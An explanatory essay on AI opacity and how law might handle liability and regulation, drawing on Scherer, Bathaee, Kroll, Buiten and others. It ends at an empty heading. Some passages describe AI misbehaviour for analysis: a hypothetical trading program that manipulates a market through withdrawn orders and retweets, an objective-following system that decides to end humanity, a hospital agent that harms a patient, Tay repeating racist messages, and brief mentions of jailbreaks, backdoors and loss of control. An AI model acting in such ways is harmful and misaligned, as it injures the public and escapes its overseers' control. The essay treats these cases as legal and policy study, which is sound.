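# The black box problem in AI and the case for identifying concrete risks before regulating

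## What it means to call an AI system a black box

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose inner workings the observer cannot see or does not understand. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term usually refers to machine learning, in which a computer derives its own rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Such systems score loan applicants, read medical scans and, in chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text. Their developers can record every input and output but often cannot explain in detail why a given input led to a given output. This difficulty is called opacity, and it can result from secrecy, lack of expertise or the complexity of the system itself.

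Opacity matters to lawyers as well as engineers. Someone turned down by an AI system may want to know why, and a court may have to decide who is liable when a system causes harm.

### Written rules and learned rules

Suppose a bank uses a computer program to decide on loan applications. In the older kind of program, a programmer writes the rules: refuse if repayments would take more than 40% of the applicant's income, refuse if the applicant missed a payment in the past year, otherwise approve. When a refused applicant complains, an employee can find the rule that produced the refusal. If the bank decides the rule is bad, the programmer changes it.

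In newer lending systems, the programmer writes a procedure for learning from past loans instead of writing the lending rule directly. The procedure finds which combinations of income, debt, account age and other factors were associated with repayment. The resulting model may predict repayment better than hand-written rules did, but it contains no line of code that you could read to find out why a particular applicant was rejected.

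Hand-written rules can also be hard to understand, though. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that government benefit systems can contain thousands of intersecting rules, more than any official can keep in mind. They also describe a rule that denies benefits to anyone out of work for more than six months in a row. The rule is easy to read, but it may still discriminate against women who take maternity leave.

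Some learned models are still readable. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses logistic regression to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. This method gives each factor one weight, adds up the weighted factors and turns the total into a probability. An auditor can see from the weights which factors raise a score. Rystrøm and colleagues call such systems "glass-box" and reserve "black box" for learned models whose logic even experts cannot meaningfully inspect. They draw no sharp line between the two, since a person cannot follow a regression with thousands of variables either.

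### Supervised learning, step by step

The loan model is an example of supervised learning, which the legal scholar Miriam Buiten (2019) uses in *Towards Intelligent Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* to show lawyers where a system's behaviour comes from. Supervised learning begins with training data, which Buiten compares to a set of questions with the answers filled in. For the bank, each question is an old loan application and each answer is whether the borrower repaid.

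The learning algorithm uses these examples to derive a decision model, the rule it will apply to new cases. Typically, it predicts the outcome of an old application, compares the prediction with what happened, adjusts the model slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times over the whole set.

The bank then tests the finished model on records it held back during training and checks how often the model gets them right. A good score shows that the model works on cases like those in the test, but it does not explain any single prediction, and it is only as reliable as the records used. The bank knows who repaid only among the people it accepted. If its staff used to turn away most applicants from one district, the records contain few people from there, and a test on the same records will not reveal the gap.

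In the final stage, the model is put to use, receiving a new application and returning a decision or a score. Some systems keep learning after this point, and Buiten notes that even their published source code would show only a snapshot.

### What is inside a neural network

Many of the models people call black boxes are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes them as layers of simple processing units, called neurons because of a loose resemblance to the brain. Each neuron takes in numbers, combines them into one number and passes it to the next layer.

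A toy neuron for the bank might compute

activation = max(0, 0.5 × income − 1 × debt − 1)

with income and debt in thousands of euros. For an applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 12, the sum is 15 − 12 − 1, so the neuron passes on 2. For an applicant with an income of 20 and the same debts, the sum comes to −3 and the neuron passes on 0. The fixed numbers in the formula (0.5, −1 and −1) are parameters. Most parameters are weights, which set the strength of a connection. Training determines them, and they then stay the same for every applicant. The 2 and the 0 are activations, and they change with every input.

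In the toy case, it is easy to see that the neuron responds to income that outweighs debt. In a real network, a neuron may take inputs from thousands of other neurons, none of them labeled. Training sets every weight only to reduce the network's error, without anyone deciding what any neuron should stand for.

A person can see every number in an AI system and still be unable to explain its behaviour. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand those lines. After training, the same network consists of millions of weights. Researchers can print all the weights and compute any activation, but they can explain how the network tells a cat from a dog only by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic.

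Lillicrap and Kording argue that understanding a system in any meaningful sense means having a compact description of it, and that a network trained on a complicated world may not have one, because most of what it contains is detail about that world. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three short rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a summary for the board game Go, and a few good rules of thumb leave most of the skill unexplained. Shrinking a network does not help much. Image-recognition networks of the time could not readily be reduced below about 100,000 parameters, and the smaller versions were no easier to understand.

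This is a conjecture about large networks, made with the caveat that someone may find an intermediate language for describing them. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, have since made progress, particularly on language models. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the inner workings of models "remain poorly understood".

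### Three sources of opacity and what disclosure can do about them

If full access to the numbers does not explain a model, a law that orders companies to disclose more will help in only some cases. The sociologist Jenna Burrell gave the standard account of the difference in 2016. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), she separated three forms of opacity so that each could be matched with a suitable remedy.

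One reason an AI system can be a black box is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. A bank, for example, may know how its model works but not tell anyone outside. Disclosure solves this problem almost by definition, and a company with a fair claim to a trade secret can disclose to a court or a regulator instead of the public.

Technical illiteracy can also make an AI system a black box. Publishing the code doesn't help an applicant who can't read it unless someone explains it in plain language, such as the company itself, an expert witness or a watchdog with engineers on its staff.

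The form of opacity unique to machine learning arises because a learning algorithm adjusts a very large number of parameters at once to reduce an error, while people reason with a few factors that mean something to them. Disclosure cannot solve this, because the experts who receive the material face the same problem as the experts who sent it. Research into the model might help, as might choosing a simpler model from the start.

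An Austrian case involved both secrecy and the literacy gap. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The firm invoked a trade secret and told the customer that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which did little to explain the refusal. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that national law may not impose a blanket bar on requests for information about such assessments when a trade secret is at stake. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

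That ruling deals with secrecy. The Court also held that merely handing over an algorithm would not count as an explanation, because it is not concise and intelligible enough for the person concerned. Telling the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result could count as one. Neither remedy would address Burrell's third form of opacity, but the case did not require that. An expert in the proceedings had asked for a formula and the value attached to each factor, which sounds like a scorecard that a specialist could have read.

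### Black-box and white-box access

"Black box" also describes a level of access to a system. With black-box access, a person can only enter inputs and study the outputs. White-box access lets them inspect and alter the internals. They can read the weights and activations, calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the result, and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) took these terms from software testing. They place grey-box access between the two. It reveals some internals, such as the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers. They also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

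Developers largely decide who gets what kind of access to their models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies often restrict outside evaluators of the most capable models to black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to internals as "highly limited".

A system can be a black box because people lack access to its workings or because they cannot understand them even with access, and confusing the two causes a good deal of trouble in policy debates. A scorecard with ten weights is a black box to an auditor who can only submit test applications, but only until the firm discloses the weights. A large neural network can remain a black box even to engineers with access to every file.

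### Explaining, predicting, steering and bounding

Calling an AI system inscrutable, calling it unpredictable and calling it impossible to control are separate complaints, though people often make them together as if they were one. There are at least four such complaints, and one can be true of a system when another is not.

Explaining a model means saying why it produced a past output, such as the refusal of a bank's applicant. Some explanations are more complete than others. The bank can rerun the application with a higher income and find that an extra €2,000 a year would have led to approval. This test gives the applicant something to act on and requires only black-box access. It does not show how the network reached its decision, and Buiten cautions that an algorithm's "reasons" amount to statistical correlation in any case.

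Predicting a system's behaviour means saying what it will output before it does so. For a single input, this can be easy even when nobody can explain the output, since anyone who holds the weights can run the computation and look. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) repeats the observation that researchers can simulate an artificial network completely and would still readily admit that they do not understand it. It is hard to predict behaviour across situations that nobody has run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world.

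Steering a system means changing what it does in a way somebody wants. The bank can demand a higher score for approval, or retrain the model on newer records, without knowing what any single neuron does. Lillicrap and Kording argue that the learning rule, the architecture and the training objective are far more useful than the finished weights to anyone who wants to alter a network. Steering can still fail. If a bank deletes ethnicity from its data, the same pattern may remain in its decisions, because home address carries much of the same information.

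Bounding means setting a limit that holds for every input, including inputs nobody has tried. Some bounds are easy to set because they lie outside the model. For example, one hand-written line of code can send every loan above €20,000 to a human officer, whatever the network computes, as long as the model can't bypass it. Preventing a bypass is trivial if the model only returns a score, but takes work if it can write and run code.

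Bounds on the model's own behaviour are hard to establish by testing when there are too many possible inputs to try. A form with twenty yes-or-no questions can be filled in about a million ways, and a computer can try them all. But a 100-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can be written in 10<sup>400</sup> ways, and no test programme can cover a noticeable fraction of them. Casper and colleagues write that auditors with black-box access must therefore guess which inputs matter, and that such testing has proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that set off a particular behaviour).

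These distinctions matter in two disputes. The first is whether opacity makes AI uncontrollable, or whether people can steer and limit systems they cannot fully explain. The second is whether lawmakers should make risks concrete before they write rules, as Buiten proposed. A concrete risk has a stated source in the system, a harm, a group of people who suffer it and the conditions under which they do. "AI may treat people unfairly" is too general to meet this definition. An example that meets it is a credit model that refuses reliable borrowers from one district because its training data contain almost nobody from there.

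## Does inscrutable mean uncontrollable? The legal debate of 2016 to 2018

By 2016, US courts had developed almost no standards for deciding who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. Some lawyers doubted that existing rules would work for a system whose makers could not predict what it would do. The attorney Matthew Scherer described this difficulty at length in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016).

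### Surprising behaviour and loss of control

In US negligence law, a defendant generally has to pay only for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Scherer thought AI would make this test hard to apply because developers want systems that find answers people would miss. One example is C-Path, a program that learned to predict the course of breast cancer. Pathologists suspected that the supportive tissue around a tumour might help with prognosis, but the program found that this tissue was a better guide to prognosis than the cancer cells.

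People short of time rely on rules of thumb and settle for an answer that is good enough. A computer can search many more possibilities and isn't limited to the same shortcuts. A developer may therefore want a system that can find surprising answers, even if the developer doesn't foresee any particular one.

Systems that keep learning after they are on the market make the problem worse, because developers cannot know what data these systems will encounter. A court might treat that later experience as a "superseding cause", an intervening event that relieves the original wrongdoer of liability, which could leave the victim with nobody to sue.

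*Is effective regulation of AI possible?*, a commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, doubts that this gap is serious, because legislators or judges could extend strict or vicarious liability to AI. Strict liability makes a defendant pay without proof of fault, and vicarious liability makes one party pay for harm another caused, as employers do for employees.

But compensation does not give anyone control of the system. Scherer distinguished a loss of local control, when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a loss of general control, when no human can. Either could follow from a malfunction, a security breach, a computer reacting faster than humans can, or flawed programming. Scherer was most interested in flawed programming, because a system may pursue exactly the objective it was given and still do something its designers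 never wanted. In a textbook example that Scherer quotes, a system told to minimise human suffering calculates that it should end the human race.

Rules that apply before release face other obstacles. AI development needs little visible infrastructure, can involve people in many countries and often combines components whose makers never coordinated. Outside observers may also be unable to detect harmful features in the finished system. The system is then opaque to regulators, even though its developer may understand it well.

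Scherer still thought regulation could work, partly because more and more of the development was happening at large companies, which are easy to find. Scherer proposed a new agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Makers and operators of certified systems would have limited liability, while those of uncertified systems would face strict liability.

### A trading program without intent

In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), Yavar Bathaee, a lawyer with a degree in computer science and engineering, argued that AI systems opaque even to their creators would defeat legal tests found in nearly every field of US law. Courts work out what people intended from emails, memos and cross-examination, but they can get no such evidence from a neural network.

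Bathaee separates strong black boxes from weak ones. With a strong black box, nobody can find out how the system reached a decision or which information mattered, even by experimenting on it afterwards. Experiments on a weak one can produce a rough ranking of the factors it uses.

A case involving older trading software had already shown how important evidence of intent is. A trader named Coscia had received the only US criminal conviction for spoofing up to that time. He had used a program to place large orders and cancel them before anyone could fill them, which moved prices in his favour. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy".

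Bathaee then imagines a trading program with no such instruction, a system of neural networks whose only goal is to make a profit. Its designer gives it access to share prices, business news and a Twitter account. Within months it earns money consistently. It places many orders and quickly withdraws some of them, and it has learned to retweet news articles before and after its trades. The designer cannot tell what part the retweets play.

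A share the system often trades crashes within seconds, and the system makes a profit. Investors sue, alleging that its withdrawn orders manipulated the market and that its retweets spread false statements. To prove fraud, they must show a guilty state of mind. The designer replies that the program was only told to make money and that its use of Twitter was a complete surprise. No line of code contradicts this, and for every dozen or so withdrawn orders, the designer can point to tens of thousands of legitimate trades.

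The program itself has no intent in law. The designer could have forbidden these tactics, but failing to do so is probably negligence, which is not enough for fraud. A negligence claim is also difficult, because it depends on foreseeability. Bathaee argues that if the creator could not foresee what the system would do, a reasonable person could not have either.

Opacity can also hurt people who use AI. An investment fund that uses a black box to choose shares may be unable to sue a company that lied about its research, because the fund cannot show that the lie influenced the purchase.

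How far the investors' case fails depends on which kind of black box the program is, though Bathaee concedes that both kinds are idealisations. An expert could rerun the system with the Twitter account disconnected and see whether its orders changed, but only if the firm had kept a copy from the day of the crash. The result would be evidence of what the retweets were for, though not proof of what the designer intended.

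### Bathaee's sliding scale

Bathaee rejected a legal minimum of transparency for AI, arguing that more capable systems might well become less transparent, so a minimum could amount to a ban on improving them. Regulators would also have to judge design choices they were poorly equipped to judge, and the cost of compliance would keep small firms out.

Bathaee also opposed strict liability for all AI, arguing that it works only when a developer can predict harm well enough to take precautions or buy suitable insurance. Bathaee instead proposed that liability depend on how transparent a system is and how closely people supervise it.

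| | Transparent system | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| **More supervision** | Courts apply the usual tests of intent and causation. | Relying on a system without understanding it counts as evidence of what the person intended or could foresee. |
| **Less supervision** | Courts relax those tests and ask whether the creator or user took reasonable care in designing, testing and monitoring the system. | The creator or user bears the risks that come from the lack of transparency. |

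The trading program belongs in the bottom right-hand corner. A court would ask whether it was reasonable to let an unsupervised program post on Twitter at all when nobody understood how it worked, instead of asking whether the designer foresaw these particular retweets.

That question has an answer even if the network remains inscrutable. The designer could have withheld the password or required a person to approve each post. Bathaee's remedy therefore relies on control that opacity does not remove, which weakens the article's case against strict liability. Someone who cannot predict a program's behaviour can still limit its permissions or decide not to use it. Bathaee accepts this for dangerous uses such as medical procedures, where the proposed rule would work like strict liability.

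### Kroll's reply

Scherer had already argued in an op-ed, *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks* (2017), that people can manage a technology they do not understand. Scherer thought it far more serious when a system's own creators cannot understand it than when regulators cannot, but did not consider this a reason for a ban. Edward Jenner developed a smallpox vaccine in the 1790s, about a century before anyone discovered viruses. Doctors still prescribe antidepressants whose mechanism is uncertain, because regulators require tests before a drug goes on sale. Scherer did not expect an AI version of the US drug approval system, but did expect courts to demand more testing.

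In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) went further and denied that any system is wholly inscrutable. Kroll does not cite Scherer or Bathaee, and was answering the wider complaint that software had become an unaccountable black box. Kroll calls this complaint a "category error" because critics look for an explanation in the machinery, when responsibility lies with the people who chose to use it for a particular job.

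Those people had a purpose and some reason to think the system would serve it. A bank that adopts a lending model has decided what counts as success, perhaps a certain default rate, and has presumably seen results that looked good enough. An investigator can ask who set that target, what alternatives the bank considered and why it rejected them. Kroll uses the term "intensional understanding" for understanding a system through its goals and design. The term comes from logic, where it means knowing the rule that defines a set rather than a list of its members.

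Extensional understanding, by contrast, comes from measuring what goes into a system, what comes out and how it affects people. It is useful when a company will not share its design records, and even if the company does share them, because designers make mistakes about the world. Kroll points to journalists who audited the results of a US tool for scoring arrestees and found racial disparities.

On this view, opacity is a product of power. Advertising companies often cannot say why someone saw a particular advertisement, yet they measure clicks closely because clicks bring in money. They could have built systems that recorded why each advertisement was shown, but chose not to. Complexity does not excuse this, since aircraft are also complex and still come with strong safety guarantees. A system can also remain opaque in practice when the relevant data are available but the authorities do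 nothing with them.

Kroll therefore objects to treating the harm software does as an unforeseeable side effect, like pollution from a factory, because doing so "pre-apologizes for that system's failures". Kroll would call it malpractice if an operator harmed people by applying a learning algorithm to data without considering what the results should capture.

### Why Kroll prefers validation to explanations

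Many critics of black boxes wanted a right to an explanation of each decision. Kroll thought validation would do more good, meaning checks that a system's stated requirements match its purpose and that the system meets them in the real world.

Suppose a lending model learns that well-dressed applicants repay more often. The lender could accurately explain a refusal by saying that the applicant's clothes lowered the score. But nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could raise their scores by borrowing a suit. A lender that validated the model properly would reject it before using it to assess applicants.

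Explanations can also mislead. A system can produce a plausible explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and people tend to trust answers from a machine. An explanation of one person's result also does not reveal a pattern across a group. The kind of explanation the Court of Justice described for the Austrian phone customer would help her understand her own score, but it would not show her whether the model underrates everyone in her district.

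Still, validation doesn't help her contest an error in her own file. Kroll accepts that explanations and a review of the design process can support each other.

Aviation is Kroll's main model for how validation should work. Engineers begin with invariants, properties that must always hold, such as that a surface on the aircraft always responds when the pilot moves the matching control. To ensure this, they may fit several actuators, the devices that move the surface, so that if one fails the others still work. In safety-critical fields, developers also write an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system operates as intended.

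Medicine shows how the law can judge conduct when nobody can guarantee the outcome. Doctors cannot foresee how every patient will respond to treatment, but the law still punishes those who fall below an accepted standard of care. A bad result counts as malpractice only if more responsible behaviour would have avoided it.

### Controllable, or only answerable?

Kroll shows that there is always somebody whom a court or regulator can ask to justify a system, but this does not guarantee that the system will do what that person wants. The bank can make itself answerable by keeping full design records, testing its model thoroughly and publishing error rates for every district, and the model may still go wrong when next year's applicants differ from last year's. Kroll therefore recommends regular measurement, though it detects such a failure only after it has begun.

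The comparisons with aviation and medicine support different conclusions. An invariant is a claim about how the aircraft behaves, while a standard of care applies to the doctor's conduct, so a patient can still die when the surgeon has fully met it.

The aviation comparison is harder to apply to machine learning. Engineers can promise that an aircraft's control surfaces will respond because they chose the parts and know how they work. With a large neural network, they can make such promises more easily about the surrounding system, such as the rule that sends large loans to a human officer, than about the network itself. Kroll admits that software analysis has fundamental mathematical limits, that audits may not uncover a system's whole mechanism, and that white-box testing of machine learning was "far from settled".

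Kroll claims that people can review, manage and constrain systems whose exact behaviour they cannot foresee. That is plausible for a lending model or a trading program, which its owner can restrict or switch off. But Kroll offers no argument about what Scherer calls loss of general control, in which no human can intervene. He also assumes that a system has a specific purpose it can be tested against, and general-purpose models have since made that assumption harder to defend.

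People at least control whether to deploy a system. If nobody can show that it is fit for a job, its operator can refuse to use it, and a malpractice rule would give operators a reason to refuse. But for that rule to work, courts need to know what a responsible operator would have done, a question Kroll called "almost entirely unexplored".

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, discusses liability for harm caused by AI agents, which carry out tasks with little or no human oversight. In one hypothetical case, an agent that schedules hospital operations wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer could argue that nobody foresaw that chain of events. Abungu replies that opacity and unpredictability follow from "abstraction choices", in which developers put performance ahead of interpretability. Abungu therefore argues that courts deciding whether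 a developer owed a duty of care should ask about broad categories of harm, such as whether a malfunctioning agent might injure someone. They would examine the details later, when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the carelessness caused the harm.

This response to Bathaee's problem builds on Kroll's idea that opacity is a choice. The idea is most convincing when a readable model would have worked nearly as well. If no such model existed, the developer could only choose whether to deploy an opaque system at all, and might defend deploying it by pointing to the system's benefits.

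It may also be unclear whose choice mattered. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, argues that liability is difficult mainly because of the number of human contributions between conduct and harm. The hospital might blame the developer, who might blame the way the hospital set up the agent.

### The trouble with the metaphor

Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, object to the black box metaphor itself. They argue that it makes an algorithm look like a self-contained thing that acts on people from outside, with its political significance hidden in the code. The metaphor detaches AI from the people and institutions that build and deploy it, and makes users seem powerless until somebody opens the box.

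Longo and Kudina, like Kroll, see a confusion of categories. They borrow an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a visitor to Oxford tours the colleges and libraries and then asks to see the university. They say that searching an algorithm's code for its political meaning is the same kind of mistake. Gig drivers have worked out how to exploit surge pricing without seeing Uber's algorithm.

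The critique usefully counters the idea that if nobody can read a system, nobody made it, and it fits with Buiten's remark that the story of inscrutable AI feeds fear. It is less helpful on safety. A driver who has learned when fares rise still cannot tell whether the system pays some groups of drivers less, because finding that out would take data from many drivers. A backdoor planted in a model is also a danger inside the model itself, however well the public understands the company that built it.

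## Buiten's 2019 proposal to open the box and name the risks

By 2019, several public bodies had called for explainable AI systems. In its 2016 research plan, the US government asked for systems that could explain their results to users. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee wanted a rationale for any AI-assisted decision with a substantive impact on someone's life. In 2018, a UK House of Lords committee went further, calling it unacceptable to deploy a system with that kind of impact unless it could generate a full and satisfactory explanation.

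In *Towards Intelligent Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Miriam Buiten asked what these bodies were demanding. A rule that requires explanations does little good if programmers cannot produce them or recipients cannot use them. Buiten proposed identifying how learning algorithms go wrong before choosing a rule.

### The argument in steps

1. Lawmakers cannot regulate "AI" as a single thing, because the term has no definition precise enough for a statute.
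2. The vagueness also does harm. People who hear that AI is inscrutable come to see it as a force that nobody can control.
3. Control depends on understanding. Part of the problem, Buiten writes, is that "we cannot control what we do not understand".
4. AI is not magic, however. People invented the algorithms behind it, and researchers can study the typical faults of those algorithms without fully comprehending how they work.
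5. Lawmakers should therefore make the risks concrete first, by asking which part of the technology causes them and whether anyone can contain them.
6. Only then should lawmakers choose a rule, which might be a transparency requirement, a liability rule or a limit on use. They may also find that existing law is enough.

Buiten concedes that nobody can know all the risks of AI now, and that most of the policy problems come down to risks that are unknown or hard to control. She calls making risks concrete "a first step" and does not say that lawmakers must wait for a complete list. She warns against "jumping to regulatory conclusions" before working out what transparency would mean in a particular kind of legal case, but accepts that a transparency requirement may be worth the burden for decisions that greatly affect people.

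### Why "AI" makes a poor legal category

If a statute required transparency from all autonomous systems, it would cover a self-driving car but not an ordinary one. The manufacturer of a car that automatically keeps its distance from the one in front would not know whether the statute applied until a court decided.

Buiten concludes that "AI is what we call AI". Definitions based on intelligence change over time. Computer scientists once treated chess programs as AI, but chess now looks fairly easy for a computer, and people tend to stop saying a task needs intelligence once a machine can do it. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined it as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, but this doesn't explain what "intelligent" means. Other definitions list applications, such as speech recognition and self-driving cars, but one set of rules for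 everything on such a list would be impossibly broad.

Lawyers had argued about a similar problem when the internet was new. At a conference in 1996, the US judge Frank Easterbrook compared internet law to a "law of the horse". Courts hear cases about people who buy horses and people kicked by horses, but contract law covers the first kind and tort law, the law of civil wrongs, covers the second, so grouping them under "horse" teaches little about either. Lawrence Lessig replied in 1999 that anyone who identified what was distinctive about cyberspace could work out how to regulate it.

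Buiten suggests that specialists in discrimination law may already have good tools for dealing with a bank whose model turns down one ethnic group too often. They do not need a new "law of the algorithm", but they must understand what is different about a learned model, such as its ability to infer someone's ethnicity from other data.

Replacing "AI" with "algorithms" in a statute would make it cover even more, because an algorithm is any set of instructions for a computer to follow. Buiten avoids this problem because she wants lawmakers to study algorithms without necessarily writing laws about them. EU rules on automated decisions and defective products, for example, apply to AI systems without depending on a definition of AI, although the EU's AI Act does define the term.

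### Faults in the data, the testing and the decision model

Buiten looks for faults at three points in supervised learning.

The first source of risk is the data. A program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend may learn from arrest records. If police arrest people of one race more often than others, the program can repeat the difference in its predictions. More data will not fix this if the additional records have the same bias. Measurement errors matter too. Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of flu from internet searches and greatly overestimated it. Ordinary statistical methods could have picked up information it missed, such as flu's seasonal pattern.

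Testing can fail when the test cases do not resemble the people the system will be used on. In one study, a program beat dermatologists at spotting skin cancer in photographs. Its training pictures showed mostly white skin, so it might do worse for patients with darker skin. To catch such gaps, Buiten wants developers to ensure that defects in the training data do not recur in the test data.

The decision model can cause problems even when its developers have removed sensitive information. Netflix reportedly showed some members promotional images that matched their race, although it had never asked members their race. A model may also be unsuited to the setting where it is used. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to be empathetic and to learn from the people who talked to it. Twitter users bombarded it with racist and homophobic messages, it began to write similar ones,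 and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. Tay had adapted to its users as intended, but Microsoft had misjudged how they would behave.

Buiten admits that a fault cannot always be traced to just one of these three places. Tay's problem, for example, lay partly in its design and partly in the data users sent it.

The skin cancer program is the article's best example of a concrete risk. The source is a shortage of darker skin in the training pictures, the harm is a missed cancer, and the people at risk are patients with darker skin whose doctors rely on the program. Anyone who knew what was in the training pictures could have predicted this without examining the network's weights. People discovered the failures of Tay and Google Flu Trends, by contrast, because the outputs were visibly wrong. Buiten's method can explain such failures afterwards, but her examples give less evidence that it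 would have predicted them.

### Three kinds of transparency

Buiten says any transparency requirement must be feasible, meaning the producer can comply with it, and useful, meaning the recipient learns what they need to know. She distinguishes three things a law could require producers to disclose and considers how useful each would be to a court.

| | What the producer discloses | Use in a negligence case | Use in a discrimination case |
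|---|---|---|---|
| **Input** | The data used for training, testing and operation | Can reveal gaps or errors in the data | Can reveal past inequality in the data, but not whether the model discriminates |
| **Process** | How the model uses each factor and how much each one matters | Can help show what went wrong | Lets the claimant change one factor at a time, if they also have the inputs |
| **Outcome** | The results, including how they differ between groups or change when someone alters an input | Shows a harmful result, but not its cause | May be enough to make the other side justify its decisions |

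Buiten expects producers to find input and outcome transparency easier to provide than process transparency, because complex models are hard to explain and some keep changing after release.

Suppose the skin cancer program tells a doctor that a mole is harmless, and the patient later learns that it was cancer. To win a negligence case against the producer, the patient must normally prove that the producer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. The wrong result alone does not help much in proving this. The training data might show that the producer used hardly any pictures of skin like the patient's. An account of how the model reached its result might show whether that gap affected it.

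The patient may still struggle to prove causation, because the program only gave advice and the doctor made the decision. If several firms built the program, the patient also has to work out which one made the mistake. A court cannot ask an algorithm to clarify an answer, as it could a human witness, so the producer must decide in advance what the system will record. Even with those records, Buiten expects judges and injured people to remain at a disadvantage against the experts who made the system.

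Discrimination cases are different because a claimant can sometimes succeed without identifying the cause. A bank might approve 600 of 1,000 applicants from one ethnic group and 400 of 1,000 from another, even though the two groups have similar finances. Suppose the bank discloses its input data, which don't list ethnicity. The disclosure doesn't rule out discrimination, because the model may have inferred ethnicity from home addresses. But the presence of addresses wouldn't prove discrimination either, since data that can reveal ethnicity don't always lead to discriminatory results.

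With access to the model, an applicant could submit the same application with a different address and compare the answers. Approval rates alone could also be enough evidence. In some US employment cases, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or gender can shift the burden of proof to the employer. Buiten thinks this approach could be much more workable than requiring a detailed explanation of how sensitive information affected one person's result.

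Sometimes no kind of transparency will be enough. A learned model optimises over many past decisions, while fundamental rights protect individuals through reasoning and interpretation. If an explanation cannot satisfy a court, Buiten suggests asking whether a human should make the decision instead.

Designing systems that explain their decisions also takes time, and a model simple enough to explain may be less accurate. The burden could be heaviest for small companies. Buiten would therefore accept less transparency for minor decisions, where overall performance statistics might be enough, and demand more for decisions about loans, jobs or parole.

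### Negligence or strict liability

Buiten thinks a list of concrete faults can help lawmakers choose between negligence and strict liability, but can't settle the choice. Under a negligence rule, the law has to turn a general duty of care into technical requirements or safeguards. For the skin cancer program, reasonable care could mean counting the training pictures by skin tone and reporting the error rate for each group. A producer that skipped these checks would have trouble defending itself.

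Negligence works less well for faults that no reasonable check would have found, because the producer may have done everything expected of it, leaving the patient to bear the loss. Strict liability would make the producer pay then, although the patient would still have to link the injury to the program. The case for strict liability is therefore stronger where faults are hard to discover. Bathaee drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty.

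In later work, Buiten looks more closely at who can prevent an accident. Buiten and Pullen (2022), in *Towards a Liability Framework for AI in Europe*, respond to suggestions from EU institutions that operators of high-risk AI should face strict liability. They argue that a suitable liability regime should start from AI's distinctive features, which they identify as its new ways of solving problems and its potential to decide with some autonomy. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2023), in *The law and economics of AI liability*, add that it can be hard to define how closely a user should monitor a system.

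In *Product liability for defective AI* (2024), Buiten proposes that the legal standard for a defect should reflect how much the producer and the user each know about and control a product's risks. If only the producer knows that the skin cancer program performs badly on darker skin, it makes sense to hold the producer responsible. If the producer has clearly warned a hospital and the hospital still uses the program on patients with darker skin, the hospital should bear more of the responsibility.

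### Does control require understanding?

Buiten's claim that people cannot control what they do not understand is stronger than her own argument allows. If researchers can find an algorithm's main faults without fully understanding it, developers can also correct some of them without full understanding. The makers of the skin cancer program could add pictures of darker skin, retrain the program and test it again. Buiten also suggests limiting the use of an algorithm when it presents a great risk and no useful explanation is feasible, which is a form of control that requires even less understanding.

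The claim is more plausible if "understand" only means knowing where a system tends to fail and whom it harms. A hospital that knows the program is unreliable on darker skin can send those patients to a dermatologist and keep using the program for others. If it knew only that the program sometimes fails, it might have to choose between trusting the program and giving it up. This kind of understanding makes control more precise, but it doesn't require tracing an output through a neural network, so an opaque network is less of an obstacle than the original claim implies.

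This correction doesn't change the practical proposal, and it brings Buiten's position closer to Kroll's view that people can manage systems without being able to predict exactly how they will behave.

Buiten's order of steps, identifying risks before regulating, is harder to defend. Making a risk concrete requires seeing the data, the test results or a large sample of outputs. The article's examples come from published research, press reports and public failures, but a company that keeps its model private may give lawmakers nothing to study. Lawmakers may then have to require disclosure before anyone can name the risks, a possibility Buiten does not rule out.

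The search for faults also relies on features of supervised learning, in which somebody defines the task, supplies correct answers and keeps some cases back for a test. The article mentions a system from Google and Stanford that learned to categorise objects in images without human labels, but does not work out how the analysis would change for it. Tay also fits the analysis poorly, because it kept learning from users after its release.

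A bank can eventually check whether its borrowers repaid, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot has no comparable set of correct answers for everything people might ask it to do, and no single environment that a test set could represent. Buiten's three places to look remain a good checklist for programs that score, sort or diagnose, but these programs have much narrower tasks than the AI systems that followed.

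### The right to an explanation in EU law

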